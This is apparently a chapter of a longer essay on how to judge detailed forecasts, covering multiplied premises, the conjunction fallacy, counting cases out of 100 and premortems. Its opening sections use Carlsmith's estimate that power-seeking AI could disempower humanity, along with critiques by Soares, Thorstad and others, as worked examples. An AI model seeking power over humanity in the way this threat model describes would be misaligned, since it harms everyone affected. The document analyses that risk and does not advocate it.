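The most discussed staged forecast about AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked whether AI systems with flawed objectives might take power from humanity by 2070, and whether this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, and Carlsmith published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

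| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
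| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith discussed Yudkowsky's criticism and accepted that he might not have imagined the earlier premises coming true vividly enough, and that people's reluctance to give very high probabilities lowers the product further with each added premise. He also agreed that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product was a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for the other routes. But he replied that although a long argument can exaggerate the steps involved, a short one can hide them just as easily.

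As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the low answer didn't come only from the number of premises, because a reader who gave middling probabilities to every premise would have got a much higher answer from three than from six. But Carlsmith had already spent a long time with the first version and knew its answer, and he thought the exercise did little to remove the bias.

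His answer was also very sensitive to the inputs, ranging from about 1% with his lowest plausible figures to about 40% with his highest. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it from 5% to 12%.

Carlsmith also remarked that the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this kind usually turn out wrong. That is a sensible reaction to a detailed story, and he tried to allow for it in the probabilities of the premises. But a general doubt like this should reduce the final answer only once. If a forecaster cuts the probability of each of six premises by a tenth because such stories tend to fail, the product falls by almost half. None of Carlsmith's checks addressed this problem, and he doesn't say how he spread the doubt across the premises, so readers can't tell how much it lowered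 his result.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in a note he added in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), an essay about his move to the AI company Anthropic, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He was speaking for himself, not the company. That figure has no end date and doesn't come from the six premises, so it isn't a recalculation of his 2021 estimate of 5%.

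Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report thought its 5% estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called it much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, partly because of how the argument is structured. In Carlsmith's version, humanity is safe if any one premise fails. Soares thinks it more natural to ask what must go right for humanity to survive, and to multiply those steps instead. Four such steps at 80% each would leave a 41% chance of survival, while four steps to catastrophe at 80% each would leave a 59% chance. The same cautious 80% per step can therefore make survival look unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

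The structure of the argument can't explain most of the gap, though. Soares's estimate also multiplies three probabilities (85%, 95% and 95%), which gives 77%, while Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 5%. They disagree about the second and third premises, which concern how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and what happens if people use systems that do.

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power is useful for almost anything. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five problems for these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. If he is right, the proofs give no reason to assign high probabilities to the premises about power-seeking, though Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a formal proof.

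Breaking a forecast into steps can show where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters arrived at 1% and Carlsmith at 5%, but the superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than he did and the last three much less likely. Their lower total therefore comes from doubts about how far the damage would spread. Carlsmith moved somewhat towards their view, but not far, because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him and he was unsure how much weight to give their track records on such long-range questions. He also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics.

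Their 1% is five times the product of their median answers, but this doesn't necessarily show the fallacy, because such a gap can appear even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge two steps, and one says 10% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's individual products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether their multiplied figure differed from the one they would have given directly, which is a better test because it compares each person's own answers.

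The dispute has continued over more recent forecasts, such as the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. In his review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that someone builds it, 30% that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the fallacy and answered that he had conditioned each step on the ones before, and that people who forget to multiply also make errors.

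Harms replied that calling the steps conditional doesn't make the numbers conditional. The two 30% figures illustrate the problem, because if ordinary training has failed, the task is probably hard, and the better methods are then more likely to fail too. If the second figure should be 60%, the product doubles to 5.2%. Harms also objected that the five steps leave out other routes, such as people using a powerful AI system to do deliberate harm. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that possibility separately at 8%, three times the probability he got by multiplying the five steps.

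## Does counting cases out of 100 reduce the error?

People who write down a probability for every step of a story still tend to average the figures instead of multiplying them. The frequency format, in which people estimate a number of cases out of 100, may help because readers can combine the steps by counting.

The first two steps in the vaccine article are a 70% chance that the trial succeeds and an 85% chance of approval if it does. The reader imagines 1,000 vaccines that have reached the same kind of trial. The trial succeeds for 700 of them, and the regulator approves 85% of those, or 595. Both steps therefore happen in 59.5% of cases, the same answer as 0.70 × 0.85. This is nested counting, because all the approved vaccines are among those that passed their trials.

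The averaging rule that Nilsson and colleagues suggested would give 73%. That looks reasonable as a percentage, but the error is obvious as a count, since 730 approved vaccines can't come from 700 successful trials.

### Why counts might help

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that the human mind handles counts better than probabilities. In their view, people learn how common things are by meeting one case after another, so evolution equipped them to reason about counts and not about the chance of a single event. According to the nested-sets account, counts help instead because they show that one set lies inside another, and a question about percentages will help just as much if it makes the sets equally clear.

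Early experiments could not separate the two accounts because their questions about counts mentioned a group of people to count, while their questions about probability usually did not.

Tversky and Kahneman reported the effect of counts in 1983, using a health survey of men in British Columbia. People compared the claim that a man had suffered a heart attack with the claim that he had suffered one and was over 55. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, 58% made the error when asked about probability and 25% when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. In later experiments by other researchers, counts reduced the error rate by between four and 50 percentage points.

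Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own explanation concerns the word "probability", which in everyday language can mean plausibility or how well the evidence supports something. They argue that people who have just read a description of Linda assume it is relevant, so they choose a meaning that makes it relevant. They asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word to an imaginary foreigner. Only seven of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 15 of the 18 students committed the conjunction fallacy.

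Another 20 students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description. They estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. None made the error, and 54 of their 55 explanations of "frequency" referred to numbers or proportions.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer then varied the wording with 98 students in Salzburg. In the version about 200 women, 13% of students made the error, compared with 16% when the number of women was left out. But 67% made it when the question described the same 200 women, said that Linda was one of them chosen at random, and asked for probabilities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the word "frequency" matters more than the mention of a group.

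Comparing this result with the standard Linda problem, where 88% of one group made the error, overstates the benefit of counting. Those students ranked the statements, while the students who counted gave numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves estimate that giving numbers instead of ranks accounts for a little under half of the difference. The word "probability" doesn't explain all the errors either. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, without using the word, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller.

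### Separating the format from the group

Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) tested the two accounts directly in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* They gave each of 193 psychology students one of six versions of the Linda problem. Half the versions mentioned "100 women who are like Linda". With or without that phrase, students either ranked the statements by probability, estimated percentages or estimated counts. The table shows how many made the error.

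| | Ranks | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women like Linda | 74% | 33% | 31% |
| No stated group | 71% | 68% | 60% |

Stating the group roughly halved the errors for both percentages and counts. The difference between percentages and counts was small enough to be chance, which favours the nested-sets account. In another experiment, with 182 students, the group had 50, 100 or 279 women, and its size made no reliable difference. The error was made by 42% with counts and 41% with percentages.

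Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students rarely made the error even when the question gave no number of women, whereas 60% of Neace and colleagues' students did. The answer form may explain this apparent conflict. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students had to write two numbers for each statement, the count and the total it came from. Neace and colleagues tested answers with and without the total on 236 students, all of whom read about 100 women. The error rate was 56% among students who wrote only the count, 36% among those who wrote "so many out of so many" for each statement, and 60% among those who estimated percentages. Writing the same total beside each count probably makes it harder to forget that both counts describe the same women.

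So counts can do better than percentages when the form makes people write the total, but even then more than a third of the students got it wrong. Neace and colleagues also asked students how they reached their answers. Of those who estimated counts without being given a group, only two mentioned one, and one of those two said that a number would have been useful. Readers of a forecast are therefore unlikely to think of 100 cases unless someone suggests it. One student noticed only while writing the explanation that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

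Neace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers put seven unrelated statements between the two that mattered. Counts then had no advantage over probabilities. A long scenario may hide the relation between a simple claim and its detailed version in the same way, because the two can be many pages apart.

### When people see only one of the statements

In those experiments each student judged both statements, which readers of a detailed forecast rarely do. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to estimate how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave a higher average, although a group that judged both mostly got the order right.

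Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the active feminists, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" means both sets of people. He repeated the experiment with 30 students in each group. Out of 1,000 women, they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of those who judged the ambiguous phrase had asked the experimenter what it meant.

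The two sides then ran a joint study, which they called an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they agreed on a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the effect, and Kahneman that it would not. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the phrases. The experiments differed in how many other descriptions, such as "high school teachers", the participant judged alongside it. The table gives the average estimates, and its last row gives those from a replication 20 years later.

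| Experiment | Other descriptions | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, because the clearer phrase made no difference. The second supported Hertwig. Kahneman suspected that people think more analytically about a single description but judge by resemblance when they compare several. The third experiment added more descriptions, and the effect returned for both phrases. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

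Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 Americans recruited online, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and, as in the second experiment, asked about one description at a time. With either phrase, the average estimate for feminist bank tellers was about twice that for bank tellers. This contradicts the second experiment, whose groups were less than half as large, and suggests that the ambiguity of "and" does not cause the effect.

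The same participants also read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, but the effect did not appear for him. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans, 15.2 were "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 "Republicans and are artists". In 2001, the effect for James had also appeared in some experiments and not others. Mellers and colleagues noticed that people saw less difference between the likely and unlikely descriptions of James than between those of Linda. In the replication, the gap between artists and Republicans was 18 people out of 100, compared with 49 between feminists and bank tellers. An added detail may therefore raise an estimate mainly when it fits much better than the claim it accompanies. In a forecast, a supporting step that sounds obviously right might raise estimates most when the outcome is implausible.

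Counting cases for the detailed version alone is therefore not a reliable correction. A reader can instead start with the outcome, then count how many of those cases follow the detailed path. For the story about the finance minister, the reader first asks in how many of 100 versions of the year the government falls, and might say 40. The reader then asks in how many of those 40 it falls after a March resignation, an April walkout and a lost vote in May. The answer can't exceed 40, and most people will find that it is much smaller. This order also makes the reader consider the government's other troubles before judging the detailed story.

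### When the numbers are already there

A reader who has already estimated each step has the simpler task of combining known numbers. Counts help with one problem of this type, working out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have a disease. *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, by Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved such problems when the numbers were probabilities and 24% when they were counts.

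But the probability of a story is the probability that several things all happen, which is a different calculation. Stegmüller and colleagues (2024) tested this calculation with 335 students in Bavaria. In one example, 2% of women who go for breast cancer screening have the disease, and 80% of those test positive. In the version with counts, 200 of 10,000 women have the disease and 160 of those 200 test positive. The students had to give the percentage or number of women who both have the disease and test positive, which is 1.6%, or 160 out of 10,000. Each student answered four such questions with percentages on one topic and four with counts on another, and all had calculators.

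Counts had no general advantage over percentages. They worked better in tree diagrams, while percentages worked better in two-by-two tables. In ordinary text, percentages did better once the analysis adjusted for question order and differences between students, although the raw scores were slightly higher for counts. Counts may be hard to combine because people have to choose the right total. For example, 160 out of 200 is the chance of testing positive given the disease, while the chance of having the disease and testing positive is 160 out of 10,000. Likewise, the 595 approved vaccines are 85% of the successful trials but 59.5% of all the vaccines.

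A reader who has the conditional probabilities and a calculator can therefore just multiply them. Counting cases is more useful earlier, when the reader is deciding what the numbers should be and which group each one describes.

### How counting can backfire

Counts can change how large a risk feels as well as whether estimates agree with one another. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how clinicians judge the risk that a psychiatric patient will become violent, and found that a risk felt greater when stated as a count of similar patients than as the equivalent percentage. One plausible reason is that a count, unlike a percentage, brings to mind actual people committing violence.

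That could be a problem for someone correcting for a vivid story. A reader who decides that a disaster happens in 10 futures out of 100 already has images of those 10 from the story, but none of the other 90. The reader may end up with more consistent numbers and a stronger feeling of danger. The stronger feeling might be an improvement for a reader who had dismissed a real risk, but it wouldn't come from any new evidence.

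Dividing all 100 cases among the possible outcomes carries another risk. It seems a natural way to reduce overconfidence, because it forces people to consider outcomes other than the one they expect, and earlier research appeared to confirm that it works. People who divided probability among all outcomes gave wider ranges of likely answers than people who directly stated a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

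Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that this measurement method was at fault. People who see a list of outcomes may feel they should give each one a few points, even those they think impossible. In two later experiments, more than 60% of the participants who first marked which outcomes were possible then gave points to outcomes they had not marked. Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way, by asking participants how likely their best guess was to be right.

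In one of their ten preregistered experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in a game that weekend. One group then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to eight ranges of scores, another gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the score, and a third did neither. On average, participants thought their predictions had a 60.5% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 37.7% were. Those who assigned probabilities were about four percentage points more confident than those who did neither. In two experiments on basketball games, the same exercise raised confidence by about five percentage points.

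Hu and Simmons tested whether people were using the exercise to justify a guess they had already made. They asked 1,816 people to predict how others would answer questions such as whether they preferred Thanksgiving or Christmas, and had some do the exercise before guessing and some afterwards. Confidence rose by four to five points either way, and the guesses were no more accurate. Two of the ten experiments found no effect on confidence, and none found a significant reduction.

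The researchers think that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. Someone who expects a score in the twenties gives that range many points and the others few, then takes those numbers as confirmation. Merely ticking the possible outcomes, without assigning numbers, lowered confidence slightly in one experiment and made no significant difference in two others.

A reader who divides 100 futures among a scenario's endings might become more confident in the same way. But the increases were only a few points, and the participants were judging their own predictions, whereas a reader of a scenario judges someone else's. Hu and Simmons also asked for percentages rather than counts. Counting is safer for comparing the story with the simpler claim inside it, which doesn't require the reader to fill in every possible ending.

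### Counting futures that don't exist

Readers may be able to count how many vaccines in a real set succeeded, but there is no set of 100 next decades to count. Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so for them even the original question, about one woman called Linda, can't be answered with a probability. Others treat probability as a degree of belief, which makes "70 futures out of 100" just another way for readers to say how sure they are.

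Imagining 100 futures gives the reader no new information. If a story has persuaded someone that each step has a 90% chance, they will just as easily imagine it happening in 90 futures out of 100. If similar events have happened before, real cases are better than imaginary ones because they can correct the estimate itself. Imaginary cases can only help the reader combine estimates and notice contradictions between them.

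The futures may not need to be real for that purpose. Stegmüller and colleagues mention an earlier argument that picturing 200 women like Linda makes the problem easier whether or not such women exist. But people know from experience how women with similar histories can differ, and they have no such experience of alternative versions of the next ten years. None of the experiments described here asked people to count futures in a story with several steps. Hu and Simmons came closest in one respect, since a particular football game happens only once, but their participants judged a single number rather than a chain of events.

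Counting could be most useful for stories whose steps share a cause. The candidate in the earlier example is probably a passing fad but may have deep support. Suppose he is a fad in 900 of 1,000 futures and has deep support in the other 100. He survives each stage in 30% of the remaining fad futures and 90% of the remaining deep-support futures. After the first stage, 270 fad futures and 90 deep-support futures remain, so he has deep support in a quarter of them. After the second stage, 81 of each remain, so he has deep support in half. After all six stages, about 54 futures remain, or 5.4% of the original 1,000, which matches the result from the correct conditional probabilities.

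The futures in which the candidate is a fad drop out faster, so the share in which he has deep support rises without the reader having to imagine how surprised they would be by each success. This works only if the reader included some futures with deep support at the start. If he is a fad in all 1,000 imagined futures, fewer than one is left after six stages, and the count reproduces the multiple-stage fallacy.

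The starting number also has to be large enough for the number of steps in the story. A twenty-step scenario with an 80% chance at each step happens in about one future out of 100, and a scenario a few steps longer rounds to zero. Starting from 10,000 futures leaves about 115 after twenty steps, enough to see the steps at which most of the others dropped out.

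## Does imagining that the forecast has already failed help?

Counting futures can show readers where a story tends to break down, but they still have to think of what goes wrong there. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to help teams do this before they start a project. The team assumes that the project has already failed and explains why, whereas in an ordinary review it discusses what might go wrong.

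### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a typical session. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they then take turns reading out one new reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

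One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

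Part of the benefit is social. People are slow to criticise a plan in front of those who made it, but in a premortem finding fault is the task, so nobody seems disloyal for doing it. McDermott (2023) describes attending a class on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the class time to look over the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but did not mention them.

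The technique also relies on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining why. People are used to explaining past events, and Klein claims that they do this better than they anticipate future ones.

### The 30% claim

Klein's evidence that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%" is an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. Others have repeated the figure. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) cites it when recommending premortems to people who design software.

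Collins points out in *The premortem* that, in an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, people who took it as certain that an event had occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so they could not say how many were correct. They concluded that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision-making", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy.

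Someone who would have listed ten reasons for failure lists thirteen after imagining that the forecast has already failed. The exercise is very useful if one of the extra three is what later goes wrong. But if all three are far-fetched, the list is no better, and the exercise could even do harm, because the reader may lower their estimate further for reasons that deserve almost no weight.

### What happens to confidence

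Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. Students who listed only cons were already thinking about failure, so some of the extra drop probably came from treating the failure as a fact. When the students then suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

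Nobody knows what level of confidence the plan deserved, so the fall was not necessarily an improvement.

The fall in confidence may also reflect a bias rather than better judgment. People who explain why something happened, even something imaginary, tend to find it more likely afterwards, which psychologists call explanation bias. An account of how a plan failed is also a scenario, and can persuade in the same way as the plan did. If so, the premortem counters one bias with another, and the two may not be equally strong. The students may also have taken the announcement of failure as a hint that the researchers thought little of the plan.

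In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared imagining failure with imagining success. They asked 53 students to suppose that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach, giving them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. Some then imagined that it had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. When they rated the plan again, confidence had fallen more among the students who imagined failure than in the other two groups, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. Students who imagined success did not differ reliably from those who did the unrelated task.

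If imagining any outcome made it seem more likely, imagining success should have raised confidence. It apparently did not, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation-bias account, because the groups were small and imagining success may add little for people who already expect the plan to work.

The largest set of studies on the premortem, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), found mixed results. It consisted of three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results. In the second, 708 made predictions for fantasy football, a game in which players score points from the performance of real athletes. In the third, 615 set themselves a health goal, and in the pilot, 85 solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants listed at least two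 reasons for an imagined outcome. Depending on the group, this outcome was bad (a premortem), good (which the researchers call a "preparade") or unspecified. Some studies also had a group that listed no reasons.

The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with those who had imagined a good outcome. Part of that gap could exist because imagining a good outcome raised confidence. The premortem also changed what people blamed. They more often attributed their imagined failure to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than to their own skill or effort. Participants could try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, but the groups did not differ in how much they did so.

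People who had become less sure of a forecast did not check it more carefully. The sports predictions had real results, and the researchers paid people according to how well they did, but their summary, *Problems with Premortems*, gives no accuracy figures. It reports a fall in "(over)confidence" but doesn't show how closely confidence matched performance.

People do not always blame outside causes in a premortem. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, ten teams with 68 members in total did premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. They thought of 17.8 different reasons for failure on average, mostly about how they would execute the design, how they communicated and how complicated the game was. Perhaps teams look for problems they can fix because they will have to fix them, whereas someone who has bet on a basketball game can do little except change the bet.

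### Better plans and better forecasts

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) examined the quality of the reasons, which Mitchell and colleagues had not. According to Collins, the researchers randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same project, which was to add a proximity fuse (one that detonates near a target) to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse.

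A panel of senior faculty members scored each risk blind for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as good if it scored above 70 on both. The premortem teams found more good risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The researchers had based the project on a real case whose planners had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams were also more successful at finding those.

That last result is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing accuracy, because hits were judged against real events. But it rests on only about 20 teams and one historical case. Naming a risk is also different from estimating its probability correctly. A team that lists every conceivable problem will include the one that occurs, but its list will be little help to someone deciding whether the project has a 30% or a 70% chance of success.

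Another experiment, *Premortem light* (2016), measured how well people carried out their plans. Its 48 participants, members of an officer training programme at Michigan Technological University, worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem for three challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, and got stuck on one approach less often, without taking longer overall.

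EFCOG, a group of contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. The reviewers were enthusiastic about the number and kind of risks the sessions identified, but the review was not a controlled trial.

The premortem probably does help teams improve their plans. A cadet who imagines the rope slipping will tie it differently, which makes the plan more likely to work. Imagining that a forecast has failed doesn't change how likely it is to come true, so it can help only by leading someone to a better estimate. The evidence that it does so is much weaker. The nearest test used language models, and the premortem prompt from Schoenegger and colleagues improved the models' forecasts by an amount that could be due to chance.

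### Turning it on someone else's forecast

A reader can adapt the procedure by writing down a probability for the story, and then a sentence such as "It is 2035 and none of this happened. Why?" This version lacks much of what makes a premortem useful to a team. Readers are already free to criticise a stranger's forecast, so they gain little from being given permission. They also lack the inside knowledge that made Klein's examples work. Someone on the software project knew about the laptops in the field, but a reader of a story about the next decade may be able to write only that progress was slower than expected. A friend who works in one of the industries in the story could probably supply better reasons.

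Doing a premortem alone may not make it less effective. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no reliable difference in confidence between people who did one alone and people who did one in groups, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people who brainstormed together produced fewer distinct ideas than people who worked separately, which is a good reason for Klein's rule that everyone writes alone first.

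The wording of the question matters more for a forecast than for a plan. The ten-step story with a 90% chance at each step fails in about 651 of 1,000 futures, but the first step fails in only 100 of them. "None of this happened" therefore describes only about 15% of the failures. In the rest, the story begins as told and goes wrong later. A reader who takes the sentence literally will look for reasons the story never started and overlook the less obvious reasons it could fail partway through.

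A reader judging an outcome should also imagine that the outcome itself never happened, rather than that the forecast's exact path to it failed. Otherwise most of the reasons they list may cast doubt only on the path. For example, "It is 2035 and the government hasn't fallen" is a better starting point than "It is 2035 and the minister didn't resign in March". Even then, some reasons will explain only a delay, which bears on the forecast's date and not on whether the event will happen.

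Imagining a failure is not evidence that it will happen, so a reason on the list should change the estimate only if the reader had overlooked it or given it too little weight. In the vaccine story, "The trial failed" adds nothing, since the reader has already allowed a 30% chance of that. "The factory had only one supplier of glass vials" may be new. If it lowers the chance of delivery from 60% to 50%, the probability of the whole forecast falls from 29% to 24%. Checking each reason this way keeps the reader from subtracting the same doubt twice, and it often leaves the estimate unchanged.

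Something like the blame that Gandhi and colleagues found may also occur here, though nobody seems to have looked for it. Readers can explain almost any failed forecast by a war, a recession or a pandemic. Such events do happen, and a forecast that ignores them deserves a lower probability. But a reader who liked the story can list five such events and still believe that each step would otherwise have followed from the last. To test the story's logic, the reader also needs reasons from inside the story, such as a regulator who had all the evidence the author expected and still said no.

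### When the forecast is of a disaster

Project teams want their plan to succeed, so a premortem makes them think about something unwelcome. When a forecast predicts disaster, though, readers hope it is wrong. They will probably find it easy to think of reasons it failed, and those already inclined to dismiss the warning may end up with a list of excuses for doing so. The same exercise may help readers who were convinced by a vivid account of catastrophe, by bringing up possibilities the story led them to overlook. Whether it helps therefore depends on whether the reader started out taking the forecast too seriously or not seriously enough, which the exercise doesn't reveal.

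Readers also need to sort the reasons for a forecast's failure more carefully than they would for a plan's. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst within ten years, and a reader imagines the dam still standing after ten years. The engineer may have misread the measurements, in which case the warning was wrong. Perhaps no great flood came, in which case the dam is as dangerous as ever. Or the town may have repaired the dam because of the warning.

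A repair makes the forecast false without making it mistaken. If the reader thinks the dam has a 40% chance of bursting without repairs and a 5% chance with them, and that the town is as likely as not to make them, the overall chance is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

A premortem that reminds the reader of possible repairs can justifiably lower the estimate from 40% to 22.5%. It gives no reason to think the dam is safer without repairs. If the townspeople see the lower figure and decide not to repair the dam, the chance goes back up to 40%.

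One safeguard is to imagine the opposite failure as well, in which the disaster happened after most readers had decided it wouldn't, and to ask what they overlooked. Farnam Street describes a version for teams in which half the members imagine that a decision led to disaster, the other half imagine that it was a great success, and each person writes the story of why. Klein also teaches a variation that weighs the risks of a plan against those of doing nothing, according to ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortem*. The closest equivalent for forecasts is a prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) that instructs a language model to suppose the consensus forecast proved badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low.

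Looking in both directions will probably lower confidence less than Klein's version does. That would be a drawback for a team attached to its own plan, which has reason to assume that its first estimate was too high. A reader of a stranger's warning has no such reason, so a technique that can only lower the estimate is riskier for them.

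## Does listing the ways a scenario could fail lower confidence in it?

In a premortem, people assume that the failure has happened and then explain it. Under the consider-the-opposite instruction, they write down why their judgment could be wrong without assuming that it is. Someone who gave the vaccine story a 55% chance would list a few reasons it might not come true, then decide whether to keep that figure.

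### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested the idea on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They analysed the answers of 68 volunteers, who first answered ten questions by choosing an option and stating the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing.

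In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated a probability. The table compares each group's ordinary answers with the answers it gave while writing reasons. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| What people wrote | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
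|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both options | 72.0% → 69.7% | 62.9% → 66.9% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One reason against their choice | 71.3% → 70.4% | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One reason for their choice | 72.2% → 71.6% | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One of each | 71.2% → 70.3% | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

Listing every reason cut overconfidence by about two-thirds, but confidence fell by only 2.3 points. The rest of the improvement came from people getting more answers right, and that gain was small enough to be due to chance. The effect would have to be much larger for a list of objections to lower a reader's confidence in a vivid story from 55% to 29%.

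Writing a reason in favour of an answer changed nothing, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway. Writing one reason against it improved calibration, though that group's drop in overconfidence could be due to chance. Writing one of each did not reliably help, and the objections in that group often only qualified the supporting reason. Another 44 people wrote their reasons before choosing an answer and did no better, so the order did not explain the result. Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort helps little unless it goes into finding reasons against.

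Listing reasons against turned out to be hard. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in the "against" group because they had written mostly reasons in favour. Even people asked to list every reason gave only about three per question, across both options.

People also made little use of the objections they wrote. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason people wrote for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of the first reason they wrote against it (−0.02). Readers of a forecast should therefore not expect a list of objections to correct their confidence by itself. They also need to decide how many points to take off for each objection.

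### Asking people to be fair

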